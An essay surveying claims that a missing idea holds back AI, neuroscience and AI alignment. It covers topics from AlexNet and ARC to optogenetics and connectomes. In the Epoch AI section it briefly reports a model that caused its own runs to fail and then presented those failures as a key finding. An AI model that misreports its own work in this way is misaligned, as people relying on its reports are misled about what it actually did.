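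Backpropagation doesn't identify which of a long series of actions won the game, but engineers have partly bypassed this problem. The method that the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model in 2025 has a language model attempt the same question several times, then gives every word of an answer the same credit, depending on whether that answer was better than the others. Minsky would have recognised this as the crude equal split of credit. It works because the model already succeeds some of the time and can make an enormous number of attempts.

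### A remedy that became optional

By the 1990s researchers could train networks with one or two hidden layers, but deeper ones usually learned badly. One reason was that the sigmoid, the smooth response curve they used, has a slope of at most 0.25, and backpropagation multiplies the error signal by that slope at every layer. With weights of about 1, the signal shrinks by a factor of at least about a million after passing back through ten layers.

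In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh proposed training one layer at a time. Each layer first learned to model the patterns in the layer below it, without any labels, and only then did the researchers adjust the whole network to the task. Their network misread 1.25 percent of the digits in a standard test of handwriting. For several years many researchers thought that deep networks needed this pretraining. (The word now usually means something else, training a whole language model to predict text.)

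The belief did not last long. In 2010 Dan Cireșan and colleagues reached an error rate of 0.35 percent on the same digits with ordinary backpropagation, a fast graphics chip and many distorted copies of the training images. In 2011 Xavier Glorot and colleagues found that deep networks could do without pretraining if their units had a slope of 1 whenever they were active. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the main image-recognition contest with an eight-layer network now called AlexNet. Its error rate was 15.3 percent, against 26.2 percent for the runner-up. They had left out pretraining to keep things simple, although they wrote that "we expect that it will help".

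Deep networks really were hard to train, and pretraining was one of several remedies. It had looked essential because it was the first to work well. It also brought people back to deep networks when most of the field had given up on them, a benefit that accuracy figures do not measure.

### Ideas, data and hardware

Hinton later listed four things that had been wrong in 1986: the labelled datasets were thousands of times too small, the computers were millions of times too slow, researchers set the starting weights badly, and they used the wrong response curve. The last two are ideas, but small ones that fit in a few lines of code. Knowing them in 1986 would have helped, but nobody then could have trained AlexNet, which learned 60 million weights from 1.2 million labelled photographs in five or six days on two graphics cards.

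OpenAI later tried to measure how much ideas had contributed to progress. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown calculated in 2020 that better methods had cut the computation needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 44 in seven years. Over roughly the same period, the computation used in the largest training runs grew about 300,000-fold. These figures describe different tasks, so their ratio would be misleading, but hardware and money clearly contributed a great deal.

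The shares of progress due to algorithms and to computing power may not even be separable. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that much progress depends on algorithms that only help at large scale. Researchers would then see little benefit from testing such an algorithm on a small computer or from using a large computer without it.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training machines through rewards), argued in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He also argued that building in human knowledge helps at first but later holds a field back. His examples were chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, where search and learning overtook methods based on expert knowledge. Cyc, a project to encode common-sense knowledge by hand, is an even better example of the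 approach he criticized.

Rodney Brooks replied within days that the winning methods contain plenty of human knowledge too. AlexNet applies the same small detectors at every position in an image because its designers knew that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears. People also had to label the photographs. This objection is serious because it leaves unclear what counts as a "general" method. Choosing examples after the fact is another problem. Friedberg's machine was also very general, but more computation would not have made it work. Sutton's lesson is a good reason to avoid methods that stop improving as computers get faster, but it can't be used to predict which of the remaining methods will work.

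### Causes and symbols

Many people have expected particular feats to require general intelligence. In a 2021 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a fellow researcher on AI risk, Richard Ngo observed that machines had mastered chess, Go and protein folding while remaining far less general than people had thought necessary. He expected the same of theorem-proving, programming and much scientific research. Yudkowsky was more doubtful about the trend but could easily imagine an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. An AI-assisted proof of it appeared in November 2026. This history is a reason to ask exactly what AI was supposed to be unable to do without each missing ingredient.

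Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect, argued in 2018 that deep learning was only fitting curves to data and could not reach human-level intelligence without models of causes. Part of his argument is sound, because passive data alone do not determine the effects of an action. If two lights are always either both on or both off, one may control the other, or a hidden switch may control both. Watching the lights will never settle which it is, even though the two explanations imply different results when someone unscrews a bulb.

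Language models learn from text, much of it written by people who have run experiments and formed views about causes, so their data is not passive in that sense. In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues reported that GPT-4 correctly identified which of two variables causes the other in 97 percent of a standard set of pairs. The pairs were well known, so the score may partly reflect memorized answers. In an interview that year, Pearl accepted that text written by people with causal knowledge gets around the limit he had in mind. His theorem is still valid, but the premise that connected it to AI did not hold. An AI that runs its own experiments avoids the limit more directly.

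Gary Marcus has argued since 2001 that neural networks need built-in machinery for manipulating symbols, as algebra and programming languages do. In 2022 he published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. A few months later he made a prediction that was much easier to check, listing five things he expected AI to be unable to do in 2029. They included working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and converting mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into a form that a computer can verify. He would concede if AI managed three of the five. Language models can now do much of the proof conversion, but AI still can't cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen.

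Marcus's broader claim has become harder to test. In 2025 he wrote that models that run code while they reason had vindicated him, since code is symbolic. He had always asked for hybrids, so he did not invent this interpretation afterwards. But if a network that calls a Python program counts as the hybrid he wanted, then engineers supplied the missing ingredient with an ordinary software tool, and the lack of it hardly blocked the research program.

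### World models and abstraction

Yann LeCun, who pioneered the kind of network that AlexNet used, holds that human-level AI needs a world model, an internal way to predict what will happen next in the physical world. In a 2022 interview he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within little more than a year, language models could answer such questions.

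He also argued mathematically that if a model has a fixed chance e of going wrong at each word, an answer of n words is right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. An error rate of 1 percent gives a 37 percent chance of getting 100 words right, and almost no chance of getting 1,000 right. The formula is correct if errors are independent and can't be corrected. But models now often correct their own mistakes, and they routinely produce long answers that are right.

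Both predictions were precise enough to test, and both were wrong. They were arguments against language models, so their failure does not show that world models are useless. In 2025 LeCun's group at Meta trained a world model on more than a million hours of video and fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings, and it could steer a robot arm to pick up objects in rooms that were not in its training data. If his claim holds in any field, that field is probably robotics.

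François Chollet made his claim in the form of a test. In 2019 he defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and published a set of puzzles called ARC. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People find most of them easy. Chollet predicted that larger models trained on more text would do badly, because every puzzle has a new rule.

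| System | Year | Score on the first ARC test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% |
| OpenAI's o3, within the cost limit | December 2024 | 75.7% |
| OpenAI's o3, with 172 times the computation | December 2024 | 87.5% |

Four years of scaling achieved very little on the test, as Chollet had expected. Then a model that had learned, through reinforcement, to reason at length before answering beat it. Chollet called this a genuine advance but not general intelligence. A harder second version followed in 2025, and the best systems scored above 50 percent on it by the end of the year. A third version, from 2026, consists of small games without instructions.

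Chollet said in advance that general AI will have arrived when nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for machines, so this is less like moving the goalposts than it looks. Machines can beat each version of the test, but the overall claim that something is still missing is harder to refute, because it stands for as long as anyone can find one more such task. His claim has the best record so far, because he said plain scaling would not be enough for a particular kind of problem and was right for several years.

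### Learning on the job

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2025 that the main thing missing from AI was continual learning. People become useful at work over months, by building up context and learning from their failures, whereas a language model keeps the same weights after training and starts each session more or less afresh. Patel put even odds on two developments by dates that have not yet passed: an AI that does a small company's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and one that learns on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

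Sutton agrees about the gap. He thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview published by the investment firm Sequoia Capital. Networks that keep training on new material tend to lose what they learned earlier. Sutton calls this problem "totally curable", and he and Javed have founded a company to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", has therefore named continual learning as a missing ingredient, although it is a general method of the kind his essay recommends.

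In November 2026 Patel changed his forecast. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he still held that models lack "basic learning capabilities" and are less productive as a result, but he no longer inferred a slow timeline from this. The two positions are compatible because a missing ability can be real without blocking the route to the goal, particularly if AI can do AI research without it and then help to supply it.

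Part of his evidence came from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models and spent three months inside Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research, and observed no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot examine much of the basis for these findings.

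Davidson thinks the doubling rules out the strong view, held by some economists, that extra research labour achieves little unless computing power grows with it. A shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. So could a missing idea, because a field can move very fast until it needs that idea.

### Checkable tasks and real work

METR's best-known measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length means how long the task takes a human expert, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how researchers estimate that length for each task, then fit a curve that relates it to a model's chance of success. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

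In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. But a model succeeds only half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, which is not very reliable. If its risk of fatal error were the same in every hour of a task, a 27-hour horizon at 50 percent success would fall to about 9 hours at 80 percent.

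The trend in time horizons is more reliable than their lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could more than double the horizons or cut them by more than half. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that results on real work are quite different. At 80 percent success, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for its internal research tasks, and 41 times as long as Google's. He is criticising extrapolations more than METR's own measurements, but people often base decisions on the extrapolations.

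The research group Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the two leading models each met 65 percent of the requirements. One of them ran a pilot experiment in which 22 percent of the runs returned nothing because it had set the limit on answer length too low. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 65 percent, but none of the six models tested met the full standard on any task. In research, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying what mattered. They also preferred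 their own output to better work by people.

None of the five missing ingredients predicts this pattern well. A simpler explanation is that the models are weakest where success is hard to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the acceleration concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning can use the results as rewards. Credit assignment needs a known outcome, and it may take years to learn whether a research direction succeeded. If this explanation is right, credit assignment is again an obstacle, in a form that backpropagation does not solve.

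AI may be overcoming the obstacle gradually rather than being blocked by it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. It also reports that newer models were "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two judgements are hard to reconcile, though the second suggests improvement.

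Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who expects slower progress, still gives about a 20 percent chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 through an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development. His median date for full automation is 2040. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, also reports that Erdil expects AI by next year to be able to beat any video game on the online shop Steam and make robots fold laundry at roughly human speed. Playing an unfamiliar game requires working out new rules during play, and folding laundry requires predicting how cloth will move. Failure at either task would be better evidence for Chollet or LeCun than anything they can cite from chatbots.

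## Neuroscience and the dispute over theory, tools and data, 1979 to 2026

Francis Crick turned to the brain after biologists had completed the genetic code. Neuroscientists can now record and control neurons, the brain's signalling cells, far better than they could then. But they still have no agreed account of how neurons together produce perception, memory or thought. Some blame a lack of theory, some a lack of tools and some a lack of data. Since nobody has produced such an account, the outcome can't settle the dispute as it did in genetics, but parts of each diagnosis have been tested.

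### Crick's two requests

Crick moved from Cambridge to the Salk Institute in California in 1976 and started there by working on vision. Aicardi (2016) argues in *Francis Crick, cross-worlds influencer* that Crick was drawn to fields that still lacked a general theoretical framework. Vision research was one of them. The psychologist V. S. Ramachandran described it as in "a state of confusion similar to pre-DNA molecular biology".

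In *Thinking about the Brain* (Scientific American, 1979), Crick asked for new ways of thinking about the brain and new techniques for examining it. He said that the field lacked a "broad framework of ideas" (quoted on the history website Brewminate). He also warned researchers against relying on introspection, because people can report only a tiny part of what goes on in their heads.

His requests for techniques were much more specific. Siegel and Callaway (2004), in *Francis Crick's Legacy for Neuroscience*, list three of them:

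- a way to stain all the connections to a single neuron
- a way to inactivate all the neurons of one type, "leaving the others more or less unaltered"
- a way to stain each area of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, differently, so that researchers could count the areas and see how they connect

Anyone can check whether such a technique exists, but it is much harder to say what would count as a broad framework of ideas. Crick could not describe what was missing as precisely as Muller had for the gene.

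The article had little effect at the time. Crick kept looking for a theory, and admitted in 1988 that he had not produced one that was both new and convincing. According to Siegel and Callaway, he had hoped to repeat his success with DNA, where a few well-chosen facts were enough to build a model. For the brain, there were too few facts to choose among the many plausible answers. From the mid-1980s he therefore urged younger colleagues to borrow tools from molecular biology, and in 1999 he brought molecular biologists and neuroscientists together at the Salk Institute to start that work.

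### Switching neurons with light

The existing tools could not do what Crick wanted. *Optogenetics controlling the brain with light* explains that an electrode stimulates every kind of cell around it and cannot turn neurons off with precision, while drugs are slow and not specific enough. In a 1999 lecture quoted in *State-of-the-Art Techniques to Causally Link Neural Plasticity to Functional Recovery*, Crick said the ideal signal would be light. He called the idea "rather farfetched", but thought molecular biologists might be able to make one type of cell sensitive to light.

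Six years later they had done so. Some single-celled algae make a protein that, when light strikes it, lets charged particles through the cell membrane. *Breaking Down a Rhythm* describes how Karl Deisseroth and colleagues put the protein's gene into a modified virus, infected rat neurons in a dish, and made the neurons fire with pulses of blue light. Researchers later made individual neurons in living mice fire up to 40 times a second. They can restrict the effect to one type of neuron by linking the gene to a stretch of DNA that is active only in that type. Other light-sensitive proteins silence neurons. The method became known as optogenetics.

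The key ingredient of optogenetics came from biologists who wanted to know how algae swim towards light. Use of the technique then grew exponentially, according to *Lentiviral vectors as tools to understand central nervous system biology*, and the journal *Nature Methods* named optogenetics its method of the year for 2010.

Optogenetics let researchers test causes where they had previously only observed correlations. In 2013 Steve Ramirez, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues let mice explore a harmless box and modified the neurons that were active in one part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, so that light could switch them on. They then gave the mice electric shocks in a different box while switching those neurons on. When the mice returned to the first box, they froze in fear, although they had never been shocked there. Activating a small group of cells could evidently substitute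 for being in the box during learning. The experiment did not show how those cells had come to represent the box, or what the rest of the brain does with their signals.

Even the causal conclusions need care. *Fast and reversible neural inactivation in macaque cortex by optogenetic stimulation* points out that an animal may change its strategy when researchers impair its performance, which can reroute information through the brain. More troubling, Timothy Otchy and colleagues found in 2015 that briefly silencing the motor cortex of rats severely disrupted a learned movement, but rats whose motor cortex had been permanently destroyed recovered the same skill without retraining. The sudden silencing had probably disturbed other regions that could produce the movement on their own.

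Crick was right that neuroscience needed this tool, since it made a new class of experiments possible. But after two decades of using it, neuroscientists still have no broad framework of the kind he asked for.

### The binding problem

Some neuroscientists named a more definite conceptual barrier. Different neurons in the visual system respond to different features, such as colour and shape, yet people see whole objects. The binding problem is how the brain keeps track of which features belong together. Suppose a brain had only four detectors, for red, green, square and circle:

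```
Scene                               Active detectors
Red square and green circle         red, green, square, circle
Green square and red circle         red, green, square, circle
```

The same detectors respond to both scenes, so this brain could not tell them apart. People sometimes make this mistake. In 1982 Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt showed volunteers coloured letters for a fraction of a second, and the volunteers often reported seeing one letter in another's colour. A man with damage to both parietal lobes, which help direct attention, made such errors even when he could look for several seconds.

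One solution would be to have a separate neuron for every combination. But 50 colours, 1,000 shapes and 1,000 positions already make 50 million combinations, and adding 20 directions of movement makes a billion. In 1981 Christoph von der Malsburg proposed that the brain uses timing instead. Neurons that respond to the same object would fire in step, and neurons that respond to different objects would fire at different moments:

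```
Time:       1   2   3   4   5   6
Red         x       x       x
Square      x       x       x
Green           x       x       x
Circle          x       x       x
```

In 1989 Charles Gray, Wolf Singer and colleagues found support for the idea by recording from neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Two groups of neurons that responded to separate parts of the scene fired in step, roughly 40 to 60 times a second, when one long bar of light moved across both parts. They were less synchronised when two short bars moved in the same direction, and not synchronised when the bars moved in opposite directions. Crick and Christof Koch soon suggested that such rhythms might also explain consciousness.

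Michael Shadlen and Anthony Movshon published the main criticism of the synchrony hypothesis in 1999. They argued that synchrony could at most label features that belong together, after some other process had worked out which features those were. The hypothesis therefore left out the hardest part of the problem. They also doubted that a neuron with thousands of inputs could pick out the few whose synchrony was not due to chance.

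Experiments also counted against the hypothesis. In 2003 Alexander Thiele and Gene Stoner showed monkeys overlapping stripes that can look like one moving pattern or like two patterns sliding across each other. Synchrony between neurons did not depend on which the stripes resembled. In 2010 Supratim Ray and John Maunsell found that the frequency of the rhythm changes with contrast, so neurons responding to parts of one object that differ in contrast would not stay synchronized. By then Crick and Koch had stopped regarding synchrony as sufficient for consciousness.

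Many researchers still think that rhythms help brain regions communicate, but few now treat synchrony as the general solution to binding. Others, such as Vincent Di Lollo in 2012, argue that the general problem is ill-posed because it assumes that the brain separates features and then has to reassemble them, while many neurons respond to combinations from the start. In 2019 Anupam Garg, Edward Callaway and colleagues found many neurons tuned to both colour and orientation at the first stage of visual processing in the monkey cortex. This finding weakens the assumption behind the problem, but it does not explain why people sometimes see letters in the wrong colours. The binding problem is therefore undecided, though some evidence suggests that it will partly dissolve.

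It did not delay the rest of vision research in the meantime. Since 2014, for example, neuroscientists have predicted the responses of neurons in the monkey visual cortex fairly well using artificial networks that were trained to recognise photographs and had no synchrony built in.

### Mapping the wiring

Others thought the field mostly lacked data. Yuste and Church (2014) wrote that explaining how the brain represents a particular person, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston, was "currently an insurmountable obstacle", because researchers had to move from measuring one neuron to understanding large groups of them. They compared measuring one neuron to trying to follow a film by watching a single pixel on a television screen.

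Besides recording activity, researchers can get more data by mapping every neuron and connection, which produces a wiring diagram called a connectome. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues published the first in 1986, for the millimetre-long worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. They traced its 302 neurons and several thousand synapses (the junctions between neurons) by hand through thousands of electron microscope images.

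The map has supported some good predictions, although forty years later nobody can fully explain the worm's behaviour, and critics often cite this as proof that wiring diagrams explain little. In 2017 Gang Yan, William Schafer, Albert-László Barabási and colleagues used the map to calculate which neurons the worm needs to control its muscles. They identified one called PDB, whose function nobody knew, and when they destroyed it with a laser, the worms bent their bodies abnormally in large turns. They also correctly predicted that, within one class of six similar motor neurons, destroying certain individual cells would affect movement and destroying others would not.

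In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues used optogenetics to activate the worm's neurons one at a time while recording the others, and measured more than 23,000 pairs. Signals often spread differently from what a model based on the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach other cells without passing through a synapse. The wiring diagram doesn't show these links.

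In October 2024 the large FlyWire collaboration published the complete connectome of an adult fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a very simple simulation in which every neuron added up its inputs and fired when they passed a threshold. The strength of each connection depended on its number of synapses, and whether it would excite or inhibit was estimated from the microscope images. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it predicted which other neurons would respond and which ones the fly needed to extend its mouthparts. They checked such predictions in living flies, partly with optogenetics, and roughly nine in ten were right. This is impressive for a model with almost no detail about individual cells. However, the researchers tested only feeding and grooming, which involve fairly short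 paths from sensation to movement, so memory or decision-making may be much harder to predict.

Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues took a different approach to the fly's visual system, also in 2024. They built a network with the real wiring of the circuits that detect motion, but did not know how strong each connection was or how quickly each cell responded. They set these unknown values by training the network to detect motion in videos. The trained network matched recordings from 26 earlier studies, none of which they had used in training. Their method needed both the wiring map and a correct idea of what the circuit was for.

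In his 1979 article, Crick gave a well-known example of an impossible request: the exact wiring of a cubic millimetre of brain tissue and the firing of all its neurons. In 2025 the MICrONS project came close to fulfilling it. Its researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched videos, then mapped a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, which contained more than 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. They found that neurons with similar preferences connect to each other more often than their positions alone would predict, even across layers and visual areas. People had corrected the automatic tracing for only a small share of the cells, so many more results may follow. So far the map has mostly confirmed and extended rules that neuroscientists already suspected.

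Wiring diagrams have worked best where researchers already had a definite question about a known behaviour. These results don't support the view that the diagrams are useless, or that understanding follows once the data are complete.

### Simulating a whole brain

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist in Lausanne, thought the field had collected many facts but had not put them together. He proposed to combine them in a detailed computer simulation, and in 2009 he said building a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, based largely on his proposal, with a planned budget of about one billion euros over a decade.

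Many neuroscientists objected that nobody knew enough to build such a simulation, and that the result would be as hard to understand as a real brain. In 2014, after the project's leaders had dropped cognitive neuroscience from the core programme, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter threatening to boycott the project. A mediation committee largely agreed with the critics. The project replaced its leadership and shifted towards shared databases, brain atlases and computing tools.

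The most detailed result of Markram's approach came in 2015 from his separate Swiss project, Blue Brain. He and his colleagues simulated about 31,000 neurons from a tiny piece of rat cortex. A human brain has about 86 billion. The simulation reproduced several features of real cortical activity that its builders had not specifically tuned it to produce. But it did not perform any task, so there was no obvious way to tell whether it had captured the tissue's function.

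The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 after spending about 600 million euros, without having simulated a human brain. It left a detailed brain atlas and an online research platform. It also supported personalised brain models of people with epilepsy, which French hospitals have been testing as a guide to surgery. Its failure to reach the original goal shows that the schedule was unrealistic, but not whether a complete simulation would bring understanding, because nobody has made one. The fruit-fly model is better evidence on this question and is modestly encouraging, although its builders left out nearly all the biological detail that Markram considered essential.

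### Testing the methods on a computer chip

Nobody understands the brain well enough to check whether a neuroscience method gives the right answer about it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore applied standard neuroscience methods to a machine that engineers understand completely. The machine was the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that powered the Apple I and early video games. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out the connections among its 3,510 transistors, or tiny electrical switches. With this reconstruction, Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip exactly, record every transistor and remove any of them.

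Jonas and Kording used the start-up of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours". A good method should have led them towards the explanation that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends numbers to an arithmetic unit, stores the result and repeats the cycle.

| Method | What it found | What is true of the chip |
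|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is only one physical type, though some groups did share a role |
| Remove one transistor at a time | Removing any of 1,565 had no effect, removing any of 1,560 stopped all three games, and the other 385 mattered for only one or two | Transistors carry out small steps, such as parts of an addition, and none is specialised for a game |
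| Compare each transistor's activity with the picture | Some responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown do not directly control brightness |
| Average the activity in a region | Rhythms much like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products |
| Infer influence from which activity predicts which | Several links between parts of the chip | Some were correct, but the method also missed real links |
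| Reduce all activity to a few patterns | The clock signal, and the switch between reading and writing memory | Both are real, but neither shows how the chip carries out instructions |

The methods found real structure, and some of the findings were correct, but nothing in the results separated the useful findings from the misleading ones. A neuroscientist who did not already know the answer could easily have announced a "Donkey Kong transistor". The rhythms looked meaningful but had no function, which is a similar warning for the synchrony hypothesis.

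*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* had already presented a similar idea as a thought experiment. In it, a neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows, finds that the ones with display problems all have broken video cards, and still does not know how a computer works. Jonas and Kording's contribution was to run the experiments.

In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, Terrence Sejnowski of the Salk Institute called the analogy between chip and brain "provocative, but misleading". Unlike chips, brains vary in how they respond, have spare circuits that take over when others fail, and rewire themselves as they learn. He added that in the brain "the software is the hardware", whereas a chip can run any program.

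Most of these differences should make the brain harder to analyse. Spare circuits, for example, make it harder to tell what a removed part did. Sejnowski's point about software is stronger. The 6502 is a general-purpose machine, so none of its transistors belongs to a particular game, but evolution has specialised many parts of the brain for particular jobs. The same methods can therefore work better on brains, and sometimes they clearly have. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel learned a great deal about vision by recording which lines and edges made single neurons in the visual cortex fire. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* raises another objection, that nobody knows whether the brain has neat levels of organisation like a chip's. If it doesn't, researchers shouldn't expect any method to find them.

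Jonas and Kording conceded some of these points themselves. They agreed that readers should be sceptical about generalising from chips to brains, and noted that starting up three games uses only a small part of what the chip can do. They thought removing transistors might have told them much more if they had made the chip repeat one mathematical operation. They also did not try to use the newest methods of analysis.

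Neuroscientists differed over the lesson. Anthony Zador of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory told Science News that most thoughtful people already believed the point but had not said it aloud. Jonas concluded that the field needed more testable theories. But the study does not test that advice, because nobody tried to understand the chip by starting from a theory. It shows that complete data and the standard methods of 2017 were not enough to explain one well-understood machine. A shortage of theory could explain that result, but so could a shortage of better methods or better-designed experiments, equally well. Jonas and Kording noted that researchers who study artificial neural networks have met the same difficulty.

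### Broken dominoes and the weather

In *Elusive Cures* (2025), Nicole Rust, who studies visual memory at the University of Pennsylvania, starts from the failure of drug trials for Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease, depression and other disorders. Researchers had learned an enormous amount about the brain over three decades, but the trials kept failing for reasons nobody understood, and many large drug companies gave up on developing brain drugs around 2011. Rust blames a mistaken assumption about what kind of thing the brain is.

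Rust argues that since the 1990s researchers have mostly treated the brain as a chain of dominoes, in which a gene affects a protein, the protein affects neurons, and the neurons affect behaviour. On this view, a disorder is a broken domino, and researchers plan to "find a gene, make a mouse, create a drug". But the brain constantly adjusts itself through feedback, so effects also act on their causes, and Rust thinks it is more like the weather.

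Her example of depression shows why this matters. A bad mood makes events look worse than they are, which worsens the mood. Suppose that each drop in mood causes a further drop g times as large. The drops then add up to 1/(1 − g) times the first one:

| Further drop, as a share of the last (g) | Total drop, compared with the first |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 10 times |
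| 1 or more | Grows without limit |

This is far too simple to be a model of depression. But it shows how a system can fail badly when only the strength of the feedback has changed, in which case a search for a broken part would find nothing.

Rust's diagnosis makes treatment look harder. She told The Transmitter (2025) that people know systems of this kind are "exceedingly hard to control". She is still optimistic because the brain, unlike the weather, has many mechanisms for keeping itself in balance, and a treatment might be able to use them. Researchers also have much better data to build models from. Rust said on a University of Chicago podcast that she could record only one neuron at a time as a graduate student, but researchers can now record a million at once in a mouse.

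The failed trials are evidence that the old plan worked badly for common disorders, but they do not show that the domino assumption was the reason. Researchers may have chosen the wrong domino or treated patients too late. The plan has also had successes. Spinal muscular atrophy, a muscle-wasting disease that used to kill many infants, results from a faulty gene, and drugs that make up for it have let many of these children sit or walk. In September 2025 the company uniQure reported that a gene therapy had slowed Huntington's disease, another single-gene disorder, by about 75 percent over three years, based on a comparison of only 12 high-dose patients with records of untreated people. These examples suggest that Rust's criticism applies better to disorders with many interacting causes than to single-gene disorders.

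Her alternative has had less testing. The closest example is a form of deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease that American regulators approved in 2025. The implant controls symptoms through feedback, by measuring a patient's brain activity and adjusting its electrical pulses in response. Nobody has shown that it slows the disease.

Neuroscientists have not settled the matter since. Rust was still making the case for a new plan in February 2026, in Metacast's interview *What do brains and weather systems have in common?* (2026). In June the Allen Institute in Seattle took the more confident view that scientists have learned enough about how the brain works to start fixing it, as Hamilton reports in *We finally know enough about how the brain breaks* (2026). The institute has launched a programme to develop genetic therapies for a range of brain disorders, an approach much closer to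 repairing dominoes than to controlling the weather. If those therapies work for disorders without a single genetic cause, Rust's diagnosis will look considerably weaker.

### Which theory is missing?

Many neuroscientists still think their field lacks ideas more than anything else. *Methodological Problems on the Way to Integrative Human Neuroscience* attributes the field's difficulties less to insufficient technology than to "the lack of concepts" that connect different levels of brain activity with each other and with the mind. *How far neuroscience is from understanding brains* says that researchers have no theory of how the parts of a nervous system interact above the molecular level, and that they cannot combine their rapidly growing results without one. The neuroscientist Francesco Battaglia says that the field's methods are flourishing but that it feels conceptually "stuck", and that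 a growing minority of experts agree.

These critics agree that something is missing but differ on what it is. Buzsáki (2020), in *The Brain–Cognitive Behavior Problem*, blames the vocabulary. Words such as "memory" and "attention" come from everyday psychology, and researchers search the brain for a mechanism that matches each one. They also use the same words as explanations, saying that people remember because they have memory. Buzsáki would rather start from the brain's own mechanisms and see what categories they suggest. *Neuroscience needs behavior* (2017) questions whether anyone can work out the processes behind behaviour by examining the hardware, citing the microprocessor study. It recommends analysing behaviour carefully first.

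So two prominent conceptual diagnoses lead to nearly opposite advice, as one would expect from Kuhn's account of fields without a shared paradigm. That makes "neuroscience lacks a theory" a weak guide to what to do next. Neither diagnosis includes a prediction of what researchers will fail to achieve without the missing idea, so neither has faced a test as clear as the ones that synchrony failed. The two approaches could compete on the fly's visual system, for example. Lappalainen and colleagues succeeded there by starting from the task, and somebody who shares Buzsáki's view could try to predict the same recordings from the wiring and the cells alone.

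## Claims that one conceptual problem blocks AI alignment, 2014 to 2026

Alignment researchers have described the ideas they lack in more detail than neuroscientists usually do. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, thought that nobody understood goal-directed systems well enough to aim a powerful one at anything. Nate Soares, who became MIRI's director in 2015, later argued that an AI's abilities would carry over to new situations but its good behaviour would not. Paul Christiano asked how to make an AI report what it knows, and John Wentworth asked which concepts very different minds will share. All four problems are still open. Nobody has yet built an AI that far exceeds people at everything, so it is too early to say whether developers can align one without solving these problems.

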